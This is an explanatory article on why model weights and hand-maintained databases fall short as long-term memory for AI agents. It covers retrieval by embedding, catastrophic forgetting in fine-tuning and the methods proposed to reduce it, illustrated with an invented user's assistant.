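# Why model weights and hand-maintained databases fall short as long-term memory for AI agents

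## How an AI agent keeps information between sessions

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as web search, code execution and email. Many agents now serve the same person or project for weeks, and long-term memory lets them use information from earlier sessions. Engineers build it in two main ways. They train the information into the model itself, or they store it outside the model and have software retrieve the relevant piece when the agent needs it. Critics say that training in new facts can damage old ones, and that nobody can open the model and read what it holds. They also say that outside stores depend on people to keep them current, and that the usual way of searching them doesn't show why one note came up and another did not.

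Agents need some form of memory because a language model keeps nothing from one request to the next. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Conversation state* describes each text-generation request as "independent and stateless". A chat seems continuous because ordinary software saves the text and sends it back to the model. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, developers using its Claude models normally resend the whole conversation with every new message. Anthropic is trialling a feature that keeps the conversation on its own servers, but a conversation there expires five minutes after the last request, and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use.

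### Three places to keep a fact

An invented user, Ana, has an assistant that manages her calendar and mail. In March she mentions that she has started working at Norvik, an insurance company. In September she will move to Lindholm Hospital. The assistant can keep the Norvik fact in the model's weights, in its context window, or in a store outside the model. *AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls these parametric memory, working memory and explicit external memory.

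Weights are the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. A model's knowledge of French grammar or the capital of Peru is spread across a great many weights, with no separate entry for any one fact. To put Ana's employer in the weights, a developer fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on text that mentions her employer. Some agents do a version of this while they work. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) describes TMEM, which trains a small set of added weights during a task so that the agent doesn't have to keep rereading its own history.

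Liang and colleagues list several drawbacks of using model weights as memory. A model knows nothing about events after its training ends. Weights encode knowledge as probabilities rather than exact records, so a model without good evidence can produce a fluent but false statement. Training also takes a lot of computation and risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier knowledge as it learns something new. In *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Du (2026) adds that weights are hard to inspect, asking where exactly they store the user's birthday.

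The context window is the text a model can read at one time: its instructions, the conversation so far, any documents, and the reply in progress. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes it as a "working memory" and gives its size as one million tokens (words or pieces of words) for the company's newest models. That is about 1,250 pages at the 800 tokens a page that OpenAI assumes in its price examples. Ana's remark about Norvik takes up perhaps a dozen tokens, so size doesn't seem to be an obstacle.

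The context window resets between sessions, as Ding and colleagues point out, and the text in it has no label of source or authority unless someone adds one. A developer can save the whole transcript and paste it into the next session, but the saved file is already a crude external store, and this method works less well as the transcript grows. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the window fills, an effect called "context rot". Input longer than the window produces an error instead of an answer.

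The usual remedy is compaction, in which software replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary. Du gives the example of an agent that handles 50 exchanges a day. After a week, its 350 exchanges have been compressed at least three times. A rare but important instruction, such as one given once on the first day never to call the production database directly, may survive the first compression but tends to be lost by the third.

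That example is an illustration, but Du also reports results from MemoryArena, a benchmark whose later tasks depend on what the agent learned in earlier ones. Agents with an active memory completed over 80% of the tasks, while those with only a long context completed roughly 45%. The agents ran on models from early 2026 or before, and today's models would presumably score higher, but a larger context window still resets between sessions.

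An external store is a file, database or graph outside the model, from which software places text in the prompt. It can be as simple as a text file with the line "Ana works at Norvik". Larger stores support different kinds of queries. Du observes that a store that ranks notes by similarity can return those that most resemble a question but cannot trace what caused what. A relational database can list every failure of one service in the past seven days, if someone designed its tables beforehand. Liang and colleagues note that retrieval takes time and returns irrelevant text along with the relevant, and that large indexes are hard to build.

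*A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) uses the same three-way division, whereas *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) separates token-level, parametric and latent memory. Here, latent memory means the model's internal numerical states, which software can save and reload. *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) compares recent surveys and shows that researchers apply the word "memory" to different levels of a system, so one survey's categories do not translate directly into another's. For Ana's purposes, the useful question is where the fact is physically stored, because that determines who can read, change or delete it.

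### One cycle of an external store

Du writes the working of an agent with a memory as two equations. At step $t$ the agent receives an input $x_t$, such as a message from Ana, and chooses an action $a_t$:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta\big(x_t,\ \mathcal{R}(M_t, x_t),\ g_t\big)$$

$$M_{t+1} = \mathcal{U}(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

In the first line, $M_t$ is the content of the store, $\mathcal{R}$ is the operation that reads from it, $g_t$ is the agent's current goals, and $\pi_\theta$ is the language model with weights $\theta$. In the second line, $\mathcal{U}$ computes the new store from the old store, the input, the action, any outside feedback $o_t$ and any reward $r_t$. Most deployed agents run the model with fixed weights, so everything they learn has to be stored in $M$.

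Du stresses that $\mathcal{U}$ should do more than add lines to a file. In a good design it also summarises, merges duplicates, ranks records by importance, settles contradictions and sometimes deletes records. Hu and colleagues accordingly split it into two operators, one that forms candidate memories from what just happened and one that integrates them into the existing store. They also note that an agent need not run every operator at every step. Some agents read from memory only once, at the start of a task.

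Ana's March session runs to forty messages, and in one of them she says she has to be at Norvik by nine because it is her second week. When the session ends, software passes the transcript to a language model with instructions to extract anything worth keeping. The model returns a short record that Ana has worked at Norvik since March. The software then puts dates and names into a standard form, checks for a duplicate record, and attaches the time, the source message and a level of confidence. Du recommends these steps for what engineers call the write path.

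Next comes indexing. The software computes a numerical fingerprint of the record, an embedding, and saves it beside the text.

In April Ana asks for a draft letter to her HR department. Her request contains neither "Norvik" nor "employer". The software computes an embedding of the request, compares it with every embedding in the store, and copies the closest records, say the top five, into the prompt. The model that answers from these records, called the reader, can address the letter to Norvik only if the Norvik record is among them.

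Du warns that a user's own words often make a poor search query. Someone who asks "Why did that crash?" may need a crash log from two sessions ago that looks nothing like the question. Many systems therefore have a model rewrite the question before searching, or send several versions of it and combine the results.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. A separate model, trained for this purpose, gives texts with related meanings similar lists. OpenAI's two current embedding models return 1,536 and 3,072 numbers by default, whether the text is three words or three pages long. A person can't tell what the text says by looking at the list, since no single number corresponds to "employer" or "Ana".

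The common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. It treats each list as an arrow from the origin and takes the cosine of the angle between two arrows. For a query $\mathbf{q}$ and a stored record $\mathbf{m}$, each with $n$ numbers,

$$\cos(\mathbf{q}, \mathbf{m}) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i m_i}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i^2}}$$

The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The length of the arrows drops out. With invented embeddings of only two numbers, and the question "Where does Ana work?" at (3, 1), the sums look like this:

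| Stored record | Embedding | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Ana works at Norvik | (5, 2) | 0.998 |
| Ana starts at Lindholm on Monday | (4, 2) | 0.990 |
| Ana is allergic to peanuts | (1, 4) | 0.537 |

The peanut row's score, for instance, is (3×1 + 1×4) / (√10 × √17), or 7 divided by 13.04. The ranking correctly puts the allergy last, but it also puts the old employer slightly above the new one. The formula can't correct this because it doesn't include dates.

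Cosine similarity itself may be an unreliable measure. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied a family of linear models simple enough to solve exactly. For some of these models the cosine similarities are not unique, and for others they depend on regularization, a setting that engineers use to keep a model from fitting its data too closely. The proof covers only linear models. They argue that the concern extends to deep networks but don't prove it, so their result is a reason to test an embedding model before relying on it, not proof that embedding search fails.

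### What Ana needs

Over Ana's year, the assistant must meet four demands. The simplest is to retain what it learns. In April she mentions once that she is allergic to peanuts, and the assistant must still remember this in December, after months of learning other things.

It must also revise what it has stored. When Ana writes in September that she starts at Lindholm on Monday, her letters must stop naming Norvik as her employer. Du's example of failure is an assistant that sends a birthday card to the user's former partner at an old address, because the store holds both the 2022 and 2024 addresses and the assistant can't tell which is current. Overwriting Norvik would also be a mistake, because Ana may well ask at tax time where she was working in March.

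The assistant then has to strengthen some memories and drop others. It should keep Ana's shift pattern at the hospital, which matters every day, and drop the door code at Norvik, which will never matter again. Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe the tradeoff in *Learning to Remember*. A system that records everything collects noise and private data, but a selective one can miss a rare fact that turns out to matter. Dropping a memory completely is also hard, because, as Ding and colleagues point out, a document removed from an index still influences the summaries and saved prompts that drew on it.

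Finally, an assistant should be able to trace what it remembers. If Ana asks why it thinks she works at Lindholm, it should be able to produce her September message and the Norvik record that the message replaced. Ding and colleagues use the word provenance for the source, time and transformation that produced a piece of stored information. A store that keeps only a summary fails here because the evidence for the summary is gone. Tools for undoing a bad change are even scarcer. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues catalogued, 27 offer any way to roll a memory back.

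### The complaints and the scores behind them

In *A Scenario-Driven Cognitive Approach to Next-Generation AI Memory*, Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) criticize existing systems on four grounds. They argue that storage in model weights suffers from catastrophic forgetting and that traditional databases "rely heavily on manual updates". They also argue that rigid resource allocation makes systems keep irrelevant data and prevents them from reinforcing what matters, and that embeddings support retrieval but offer "limited traceability of the reasoning process". These criticisms closely match Ana's four demands.

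Cai and colleagues compare model weights, relational databases, vector databases (built for embedding search) and knowledge graphs (which record facts as links between things) on six dimensions: capacity for dynamic updates, resistance to catastrophic forgetting, integration of text with images and other media, resource efficiency, interpretability, and biological plausibility. No storage type does well on all six, and they conclude that incremental improvement will not be enough.

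Cai and colleagues assigned the scores by their own judgement. They describe no scoring rule, data or test, so another team could not repeat the scoring and check the result. Their choice of dimensions also biases the outcome, because they use the human brain as the standard throughout. Ana gains nothing from an assistant whose memory is biologically plausible. Han and colleagues also borrow terms from the study of human memory, but they warn that these terms are a vocabulary for design, not evidence that human and AI memory work alike.

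A second comparison in the same paper deserves more suspicion. Cai and colleagues rate six existing agent-memory systems and their own proposal, COLMA, from one to three stars on ten dimensions, citing "comprehensive analysis". The existing systems score between 15 and 24 out of 30, and COLMA scores 30. COLMA, a layered design on top of an existing database, has not yet been deployed or validated, so its three stars for interpretability are for a planned system.

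The complaints may still be true. Han and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about one of them, on better evidence. In their comparison, external stores have the strongest support for provenance and deletion logs, and weights have the weakest support for auditing and deletion. This is also a judgement, but it rests on a difference anyone can check. A database has a command that can delete the row holding Ana's employer, while a matrix of weights has no such row.

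The complaint about manual updates covers two kinds of work, which must be separated before anyone can test it. In one, a person opens the record and changes an entry from Norvik to Lindholm. In the other, a person sets rules in advance, and software follows them to edit the records. Cai and colleagues object to both, writing that databases need "manual intervention for updates" and that systems cannot set priorities "without explicit programming".

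The work of editing by hand grows with the number of facts, while the work of writing rules grows with the number of situations the rule-writer has to foresee. Du calls the second approach heuristic control, with rules such as "summarise every so many turns" or "expire records older than so many days", and finds that it is predictable and easy to debug but ignores context. A rule that deletes every record after ninety days needs no one to run it, but it would delete the record of Ana's allergy along with the door code.

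Some memory stores fit neither description. MemGPT, a system from 2023, gives the language model tools for searching and adding to its own memory and lets it choose when to use them. AgeMem, from 2026, uses reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, to train the model to decide when to store, retrieve, update, summarise or discard information. Du reports that the model learned to summarise intermediate results before the context window was full, without a written rule telling it to. Du also concedes that it is hard to explain why the agent chose a particular memory operation.

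## Why training in new facts damages old ones

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on "Ana works at Norvik" in March and on "Ana is allergic to peanuts" in April. The April training changes many of the weights that hold the March fact, and those weights also hold unrelated knowledge, such as French grammar and the capital of Peru. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't include a check that the model retains any of this. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem in 1989 in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, which researchers still cite as the original account.

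### How one fact overwrites another

The loss measures how far a model's output is from the right answer. Its gradient has one number per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises. To reduce the loss, training multiplies the gradient by a small number called the learning rate, written $\eta$, and subtracts the result from the weights.

Call the old fact A and the new one B, with gradients $g_A$ and $g_B$. One training step on B alone moves the weights by $-\eta g_B$. If the step is small, the loss on A changes by A's own gradient times that movement:

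$$\Delta L_A \approx g_A \cdot (-\eta\, g_B) = -\eta\,(g_A \cdot g_B)$$

The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. A training step on B lowers the loss on A when the dot product is positive and raises it when the dot product is negative. Fine-tuning on B alone never computes $g_A$, so it takes the step either way.

Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, using five open models with 1 to 7 billion weights. They trained each model on exam questions it had got wrong, then retested it on questions it had got right. Among the old questions with a negative dot product, they compared the one-third with the strongest conflict to the one-third with the weakest. On a general-knowledge exam, the 7-billion-weight model forgot 36% of the strong-conflict questions and 0.9% of the weak-conflict ones. Most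 of their twenty comparisons show a similar pattern, but one model forgot 12.6% of the strong-conflict medical questions and 11.1% of the weak-conflict ones, so the formula doesn't explain every loss.

A model with only two weights shows the whole process. It multiplies each of two input numbers by a weight and adds the results. Its loss is half the squared error. Fact A has the input (1, 0.5) and the target 1. Fact B has the input (0.5, 1) and the target −1. Both weights start at zero.

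For this model, the gradient on a fact is always a multiple of that fact's input. Training on A therefore moves the weights along (1, 0.5) until the output for A reaches 1, at (0.8, 0.4). Those weights give 0.8 for B, an error of 1.8. Training on B then moves the weights parallel to (0.5, 1) until that error disappears, at (0.08, −1.04).

| Training | Weights | Output for A (target 1) | Output for B (target −1) |
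|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| A | (0.8, 0.4) | 1 | 0.8 |
| A, then B | (0.08, −1.04) | −0.44 | −1 |
| A and B together | (2, −2) | 1 | −1 |

The model had the right answer for A and now gives one with the wrong sign, although the weights (2, −2) satisfy both facts.

When the model fits A perfectly, $g_A$ is zero, so the formula predicts no harm from the first step on B. That step does harm A, through a squared term that the approximation leaves out. With a learning rate of 0.1, it takes A's output from 1 to 0.82. After that, $g_A$ is no longer zero, the dot product is −0.28, and each further step on B damages A as the formula describes. A language model never fits a fact exactly, so its $g_A$ is small rather than zero.

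The size of the damage depends on how much the two inputs overlap. Training on B changed the weights by −1.44 times B's input, so it changed A's output by −1.44 times the dot product of the two inputs. That dot product is 1, so A's output fell by 1.44. If B's input had been (−0.5, 1), the dot product would have been 0, and A's output would have stayed at 1 however long the training on B lasted.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same dependence in the 1.5-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5, an open model. They taught it invented places, each paired with a real country. Some places had names spliced from real ones, such as Bergadena from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. The model learned all the new facts in both cases, but its accuracy on real places it had known before fell by 39 percentage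 points after a million places with spliced names, compared with 0 to 4 points after a million with codes.

They also varied how closely the invented names resembled real ones by mixing in fragments of code. As the average cosine similarity between the model's internal representations of the invented places and of real cities rose from 0.45 to 0.58, 0.64 and 0.71, the loss on old facts after 10,000 new ones rose from 2.1 points to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3. Norvik and Lindholm look like the names of thousands of real organisations, so the facts that Ana's assistant has to learn are presumably among the more damaging.

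### Twenty facts in a row

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, ran the experiment closest to Ana's case. They wrote twenty invented facts, one at a time, into Qwen3, mostly the version with 4 billion weights. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it gets colder than −10 °C. For each fact they trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, while the model's own weights stayed fixed. They then merged the adapter into the model before starting the next fact, so each later fact went into weights that all the earlier ones had changed.

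The study compared two kinds of training text. Repeated-statement training repeats the same sentence in two fixed formats. Varied-example training uses 24 different texts for each fact, including rewordings, question-and-answer pairs, a practical consequence of the fact, and a contrast with the common belief it contradicts.

The test questions, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen, were new to the model. Two other language models graded the answers both strictly, accepting only the correct conclusion, and leniently, also accepting answers that merely stated the fact. Immediately after a single write, lenient scores were 26 to 28 points higher than strict ones when the model had trained on repeated statements, but only 3 to 4 points higher when it had trained on varied examples. A model that has read "Ana works at Norvik" in two formats might therefore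 state the fact correctly but fail to use it, for example by addressing her letter to the wrong HR department.

After the twentieth write, the model's strict accuracy on the first nineteen facts was 1% with training on repeated statements and 46% with training on varied examples. On a second set of invented facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%. The original model scored 4% under the lenient grade, and 91% when the fact was in its prompt.

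O'Neill and colleagues then asked whether a fact survives because of its own training or the training that follows. They trained in one original fact, then ten later ones, and varied the training text for the original and later facts separately. The table gives strict accuracy on the original fact, averaged over 24 facts with three runs each.

| Training text for the original fact | Later facts as repeated statements | Later facts as varied examples |
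|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Switching the later facts to varied examples raised retention by 37.6 points (95% confidence interval 28.9 to 46.3). Switching the original fact to varied examples changed retention by −2.4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Using varied examples to train in Ana's peanut allergy in April would therefore have done little to help the model retain it. Retention would depend on whether developers used varied examples for her shift pattern, her new address and everything else added later.

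Part of the advantage of varied examples may come from changing the weights less. Twenty-four steps on one sentence all push the weights in much the same direction, so they add up to a larger change than 24 steps on different sentences. O'Neill and colleagues did not hold the size of the change constant, so they can't separate its effect from that of variety. Most of their facts also contradict what the model had already learned, and fine-tuning behaves differently on such facts than on familiar ones. Ana's employer contradicts nothing the model had learned, so the 46% figure may not apply to her case.

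The model also got worse at unrelated work. After twenty writes with varied examples, the better of the two methods, its average score on 100 questions in arithmetic, general knowledge and following a format fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. Some of the forgetting may therefore reflect a general decline rather than the loss of particular facts. A developer may be able to repair part of that decline. *HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attaches a small side network to a fine-tuned model and switches it on for general questions. The repaired models reached 93.4% of the original models' average score on general tests and 99.5% of the fine-tuned models' average score in their new subjects. These models had been through one round of specialised training, not a long series.

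### Facts that are hidden rather than erased

A model can fail every question about a fact while its weights still hold traces of that fact. O'Neill and colleagues tracked the log-probability that the model gave to a plain statement of each fact, which rises when training writes the fact in. In 54 cases after repeated-statement training, the model could no longer answer any questions about a fact, but the median case kept 69% of the original rise. Of the wrong answers, 68.8% contained material from a fact that the model had learned later. The old fact might therefore remain in the weights while the model answers with material from newer ones. The evidence is indirect, as O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge, because they measured one statement per fact and did not show that the lost answers could be recovered.

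In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found that a small model recovered some of the facts it had forgotten. They trained it on biographies of invented people. People in group A had hometowns, employers and other details from one half of the possible answers, and people in group B had theirs from the other half. They then continued training on new people whose details all came from group B's half. The model's recall of group A collapsed, then partly recovered, although no one from group A appeared in the training again. Later it declined slowly for good.

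Palit and colleagues explain this with a simple model of memory. The model's internal states for different facts share a common part because the questions share a form, such as "The hometown of … is …". At first, every new fact pushes that common part toward group B's half of the answers. This moves all the old states together, so the model favors group B's answers over group A's, but the differences between the states remain. Once the model has learned the new people individually, the shared shift interferes with its answers. Because the model rescales its internal states to a fixed length, further training then undoes the shift. Meanwhile, changes specific to individual facts accumulate and cause the permanent loss. When they subtracted the shared shift from the model's outputs, the collapse disappeared but the slow decline remained.

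Palit and colleagues also tested OLMo 2, a pretrained language model with a billion weights. It recovered old facts on its own after training on invented people with random employers and cities. It did not recover after training on real products, where the kind of product hints at the kind of manufacturer, so the shared shift keeps helping the model guess. In both cases, removing the strongest direction from each weight update restored most of the lost facts, while removing a random direction of the same size did nothing. The repair lowers recall of the new facts, and they tried it on only one pretrained model.

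### Replaying old data

The standard remedies fall into a few families, which Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, list as replay, changes to the gradient, separate parts of the network for separate tasks, and penalties on change. Replay is the simplest. The developer mixes old examples into the new training, so each step follows both gradients, and the loss on A changes by about

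$$\Delta L_A \approx -\eta\,\big(\lVert g_A\rVert^2 + g_A \cdot g_B\big)$$

The squared term is never negative, so it can only lower the loss on A, and it grows as the error on A grows. In the two-weight model, each switch between A and B shrinks the remaining error by a fifth. Twenty switches after the first round of A and B, both outputs are within 0.02 of their targets.

Developers often don't have the old data, since companies seldom publish what they trained a model on. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) used text generated by the model instead. They froze a copy of the model before each new task and mixed text generated by the copy into the training data. They tested this method, called replay, on a tiny model with 2 million weights that learned addition, digit reversal, sorting and modular addition in turn. The model forgot nothing with replay, but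 its accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed without it.

They repeated the test on Llama 3.2, a chat model with a billion weights, while teaching it Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. To get replay text, they gave the model only the marker that opens a document, and it produced medical abstracts, an essay on Cinderella and Python code, much like its original training data. They then penalised any change in its predictions on that text, measured by KL divergence, which is a measure of how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ. The penalty almost eliminated the drop in its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge. Ordinary training on replay text from another model's training data caused more forgetting than no replay, because the model then had to learn a second new body of text.

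Text that a model generates at random would almost never mention Ana, so self-generated replay might protect the assistant's French and arithmetic but would do little to preserve its memory of her allergy.

### Protecting the weights that matter

In 2017 Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, which lets training on B change some weights more freely than others. It adds a penalty to the loss on B:

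$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,\big(\theta_i - \theta^{*}_{A,i}\big)^2$$

Here $\theta^{*}_{A,i}$ is the value of weight $i$ after training on A, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. $F_i$ is the Fisher information for that weight, roughly the average squared gradient on the old data. It is large when a small change to the weight would alter the model's predictions about A.

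The two-weight model shows a weakness in this method. The Fisher values for A are 1 and 0.25, the squares of its inputs. Among all the weights that fit B exactly, the penalty is smallest at about (0.59, −1.29), which gives −0.06 for A. That is better than −0.44 but still far from 1. The penalty at the perfect answer, (2, −2), is almost four times as large, because the formula penalizes each weight's change separately and doesn't account for the two large changes canceling out in the output for A.

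EWC has had mixed results in language models. Yang and colleagues compared it with ordinary fine-tuning on the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen 2.5. With EWC, the model forgot 36.8% of the medical questions it had known, down from 46.5%, but forgetting rose from 9.3% to 17.2% on a set of school science questions. Kaplan and colleagues tried EWC, LoRA, weight decay and a plain penalty on weight change. All four left accuracy on old facts between 0.78 and 0.84, close to ordinary fine-tuning.

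Some methods choose in advance which part of the network to change. In *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-weight model to choose which layers to change for each new passage, rewarding it for remembering earlier passages. After 100 passages in sequence, it correctly answered 20.46% of questions about the earlier ones, compared with 1.30% for an older method that didn't choose layers. But the original model scored 28.17% on the same questions without reading any of the passages, so the full series of training destroyed more correct answers than it added. Always changing the last ten layers scored 20.10%, so learning which layers to change barely improved the result.

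The optimiser, the program that turns gradients into steps, also contributes to forgetting. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces much of the forgetting after a change of subject matter to the output weights for words that the new text rarely uses. Each training step slightly lowers the probability of those words. Adam, a widely used optimiser, magnifies this effect because it rescales each weight's step by the size of its recent gradients. Raising one constant in that rescaling, for those words only, removed 39.4% to 67.9% of the forgetting in seven settings without using old data.

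### Keeping updates at right angles

A developer can try to prevent the damage by making the dot product of the two gradients zero. Orthogonal methods do this by removing the part of each update on B that would change the output for A. In the two-weight model, an update that keeps the output for A unchanged can only move the weights along (−0.5, 1) or in the opposite direction. Along that line from (0.8, 0.4), the weights that fit B exactly are (2, −2).

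Yang and colleagues tested two methods of this kind, OGD and A-GEM, on the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen 2.5. With OGD, the model forgot 0.7% of the general-knowledge exam questions it had known, and with A-GEM 0.5%, compared with 21.4% under ordinary fine-tuning. But with both methods it learned only about 19% of the new questions, instead of 24.8%. Their own method freezes every weight where the old and new gradients have opposite signs and updates the rest. With it, the model forgot nothing and matched ordinary fine-tuning on new questions. However, they computed the old gradients from the same questions they later used to measure forgetting. When only some of the old questions were available, their method still reduced forgetting by 59.1% to 81.7%, which is a fairer estimate of how well it would work in practice.

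A method called O-LoRA needs no old questions. It keeps the adapters from earlier facts and adds a penalty that pushes each new adapter away from them:

$$L_k = L_{\text{new fact}} + \lambda \sum_{i<k} \big\lVert A_i A_k^{\top} \big\rVert^2$$

$A_k$ is the part of adapter $k$ that reads the model's internal state, and the penalty is zero when the directions the new adapter reads don't overlap with those any older adapter reads. O'Neill and colleagues tested O-LoRA with their twenty facts. The penalty cut the measured overlap between adapters from 0.0076 to 0.0029, as intended. Accuracy on questions that required applying earlier facts was 44.4% without the penalty and 46.7% with it, a difference too small to count as an improvement.

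But the adapters' overlap was already close to 0 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the penalty could reduce it only slightly. Separating the adapters from each other also doesn't keep a new adapter from interfering with an old fact. A question about Norvik and a question about peanuts may produce similar internal states, in which case the new adapter will respond to both.

*A Spectral Perspective on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that a small minority of directions in a network's weights accounts for a disproportionate share of the forgetting, and that protecting those directions reduces it with little harm to new learning. But the set of directions that orthogonal methods protect grows with every task, leaving fewer free for the next one.

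### Holding the outputs still

Distillation restricts what the model says instead of how its weights move. The developer freezes a copy of the model as a teacher and fine-tunes the original as a student, with a penalty whenever the student's predicted probabilities drift away from the teacher's:

$$L = L_{\text{new facts}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\text{teacher} \,\Vert\, \text{student}\big)$$

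Kaplan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 on 8,000 questions it could already answer and 8,000 it couldn't. Under ordinary fine-tuning, its accuracy on other facts it had known peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new answers. Training only on answers it knew caused no such fall, so the new facts caused the drop. With distillation, accuracy fell by only about 2 points, and the model learned nearly as many new answers. The model also kept most of its old facts when the researchers trained only its attention layers, which move information between words, but then it learned almost none of the new ones.

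The old facts in this test came from the model's original training, and the new ones arrived in a single batch. The experiment shows that a model can learn 8,000 new facts and still recall old ones, such as the capital of Peru. It doesn't show whether a fact added after the original training would survive a hundred later rounds of training.

O'Neill and colleagues tested that with another kind of distillation, in which the teacher has the new fact in its prompt and the student learns to answer the same way without it. After twenty writes, a student trained to copy answers the teacher wrote in advance correctly answered 13% of the questions about earlier facts. A student that wrote its own answers and learned to match the teacher's probabilities word by word scored 27% or 31%, depending on the exact penalty. Plain fine-tuning on varied examples did better, at 46%.

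Reinforcement learning can also keep a model's outputs close to the old ones, even without a penalty. The model writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) trained dozens of copies of a 3-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 on mathematics, science questions or using software tools. Some copies were trained with reinforcement learning and others with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model copies supplied answers. At equal scores on the new task, reinforcement learning hardly changed scores on older and unrelated tests, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them, most steeply for mathematics.

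Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a measurement that would predict forgetting. In a small image classifier, the KL divergence between the old and new model on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained at most 58%. Among the language models, the KL divergence explained 71%, and they attributed the rest to noise. They also built a set of correct labels for the classifier that were as close as possible to the original model's predictions. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which suggests that how far the model's predictions move matters more than the training method.

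However, they tested skills, and single facts are harder to teach with reinforcement learning, which can only reward answers the model sometimes gives. A model with no training data about Ana would almost never name Norvik as her employer, so there would be nothing to reward.

### Continued pretraining on newer text

The results look better when developers update a model with large amounts of recent web text instead of a list of facts. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) continued training six open models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on web pages dated after each model's knowledge cutoff. Training on 6 billion better-filtered tokens worked about as well as training on 40 billion. Five of the six models improved on questions about news from after the cutoff. Five also improved on questions about older news, where a continual-learning researcher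 would have expected a loss.

Overlap between the text collections probably explains much of this. Only about 30% to 40% of the web addresses in each collection were new, and the rest had appeared in earlier ones. The new training therefore unintentionally repeated a good deal of old material, much as replay would.

A model can also improve on average while forgetting many particular facts. On true-or-false questions about older news, the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 changed 26.0% of its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, for a net gain of 16.7 points. For an 8-billion-weight Llama model, the figures were 8.2% and 8.5%. Some of these changes must be lucky or unlucky guesses, since guessing gets about half of such questions right. Even so, a better average would not help Ana if the model forgot her allergy. New web pages also don't repeat private facts like hers, so this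 method is better suited to keeping a model up to date with public events.

### Lack of room or the order of training

In the two-weight example, the model could fit both facts but lost one because of the order in which it learned them. It could not also fit a third fact with input (1, 1) and target 1. Only the weights (2, −2) fit both A and B, and they give 0 for the third input, so no order of training could satisfy all three facts.

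Marek and colleagues produced this second kind of forgetting on purpose. Modern language models can store an estimated 2 to 4 bits per weight. They trained one model with 6 million weights on about 20 tokens per weight and another on 17,000 tokens per weight, which nearly filled it. They then taught both more Spanish while penalising changes to their predictions on the text they had already learned from. The lightly trained model improved at Spanish and kept its English. The nearly full model could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other, however they set the penalty.

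In these experiments, models with spare capacity forgot less when trained at a lower learning rate, but they needed proportionally more steps, and below a certain rate the extra steps brought no further benefit. Replay allowed fast training without much forgetting. Most of the experiments used models with at most 46 million weights and a single new task, and each model's spare capacity was inferred from its size and the length of its training.

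Kaplan and colleagues instead emphasize overlap between facts, which they argue causes the damage. Their model, the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen 2.5, learned a million facts about places with coded names and forgot almost nothing, so it evidently had spare capacity. The two results are compatible because Marek and colleagues deliberately filled their model.

Small models on the market may be closer to full than Qwen was. Marek and colleagues cite some trained on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight. In Öncel and colleagues' experiments, the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2, trained on roughly 600 tokens per weight, learned the most from recent text. The smallest Llama model, trained on up to about 9,000, learned nothing and lost a little. They call this only a correlation, and the 8-billion-weight Llama does not fit the pattern, since it learned little despite a moderate 1,900 or so.

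A model can also run out of room for new facts over a series of updates. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes a way to write new facts into a compressed model without changing the stored file. After four sets of 500 facts, the model retained 31% of its recall of the first set. Each update used the same fraction of the remaining room, so every new set had less space than the one before.

One comparison by Wang and colleagues more directly separates the effect of training order from the effect of capacity. When they trained an adapter on all 100 passages together, the model answered 26.5% of the questions, slightly worse than the untouched model. When they trained on the same passages one after another with the older method, it answered 1.3% of the questions about earlier passages. Joint training taught the model nothing useful in this test, but it did far less harm than sequential training.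 A developer could train Ana's assistant jointly every night on everything she has ever told it, but would need to keep a complete and current list of those facts outside the model.

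## Correcting, deleting and tracing a fact held in the weights

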